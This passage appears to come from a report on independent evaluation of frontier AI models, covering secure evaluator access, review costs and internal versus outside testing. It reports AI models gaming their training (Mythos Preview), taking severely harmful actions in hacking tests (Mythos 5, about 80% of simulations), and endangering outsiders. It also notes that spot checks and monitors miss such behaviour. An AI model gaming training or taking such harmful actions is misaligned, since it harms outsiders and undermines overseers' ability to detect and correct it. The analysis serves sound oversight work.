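Even the most limited access carries some risk, since someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can use them to train another model to imitate it. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. But two of them fit METR's experience. Thieves stole a credential in March, and METR accidentally exposed evaluation results in May.

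The study mostly considers how to protect a developer's model and secrets from people. It leaves out misbehaviour by the models themselves, which put outsiders at risk in the Irregular and AISI cases. Those incidents became public two months after the study appeared.

### How secure access would work

Hurel and colleagues divide the protections into technical controls, which are the developer's job, and procedures and contracts, which are mostly a joint responsibility. To prevent theft, the developer could keep the model's weights in a secure enclave, a computing environment where evaluators can run tests but can't copy the weights. Evaluators would get only the access their test requires. They would log in with hardware security keys, and their credentials would expire automatically when the work ended.

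The two sides would also agree on how to store and destroy data. They would screen the evaluator's staff, train them in security and check the evaluator's defences before granting access. The contract would require the evaluator to report any breach. It could also protect good-faith researchers from legal claims, making it easier for them to report bad news.

Secure enclaves could resolve much of the conflict between deep access and security, because an evaluator could examine the model's internals without holding a copy that someone might steal. But several of the other protections could weaken independence. A developer that reviews the evaluator's queries might detect a thief, but it would also learn what the evaluator suspects before any report is written. A strict ban on collecting outputs could stop an evaluator from keeping the evidence for its findings. Screening evaluators might exclude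 capable critics if the developer alone decided who passed.

A third party could run the logging and screening, and release the logs to the developer only if there were signs of a breach. The study doesn't propose this. The third party would become another target, but it would hold records of the tests and not the model itself.

### Time, staff and expertise

It is hard to find good figures for how long outside testing delays a release, partly because outside tests can run alongside the developer's own. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Government tests can take several weeks. The incidents also caused delay. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and had resumed outside ones by 31 August, so that pause lasted at most 39 days.

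Short deadlines save the developer time but leave less time for checking. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 simulations of 300 steps each. If a person needs ten seconds to read a step, reading all 900,000 would take 2,500 hours, or about 35 people working around the clock for three days. Irregular's incidents were rare and usually came hundreds of steps into a run, so spot checks would probably have missed them. Automatic monitors can read faster, but Irregular says existing ones flag most of the hacking the test is supposed to include.

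Staff time is easier to count on the evaluator's side. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days on site. They produced a 91-page report and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June warning, even though that warning raised the question of whether OpenAI's staff could have prevented the attack.

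The developer also has to provide records, answer questions and arrange access. None of these accounts includes a figure for that work, but it can be substantial, as it was for the developers in NASA's Goddard experiment.

Few organizations can do this work. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Irregular counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, so one faulty environment affected three competing developers. The same shortage was apparent afterwards, when OpenAI brought in METR to help investigate its incident, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate the Claude incidents, and AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. METR was also testing new models and preparing to put staff inside Anthropic. If most reviews depend on one small nonprofit, its mistakes and blind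 spots will affect all of them.

More money could expand the supply of evaluators, and Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, but new evaluators also need experience. Even experienced evaluators know much less about a model than the people who trained it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether its behaviour changed. An outsider can't do this without the developer's help.

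### The case for strong internal testing

Developers already have this access, and they can use it on a scale that outside teams could not easily match. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It could also examine its own training methods, and found that more alignment training reduced the kind of biased reasoning seen in the Mythos 5 incident.

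Internal staff can also act earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so they discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks responsible. An evaluator who received only the finished model could have reported the behavior but not prevented it. A developer with weak internal testing would probably miss many such problems, even if it hired excellent outside evaluators to examine the final model.

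But internal teams also dismiss warnings. OpenAI's staff let the June evaluation continue, and some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly treated flagged training tasks as false alarms. Anthropic's own testing before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company learned this from a faulty test in Irregular's environment and from AISI's deliberately permissive one. It has since added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution. In simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.
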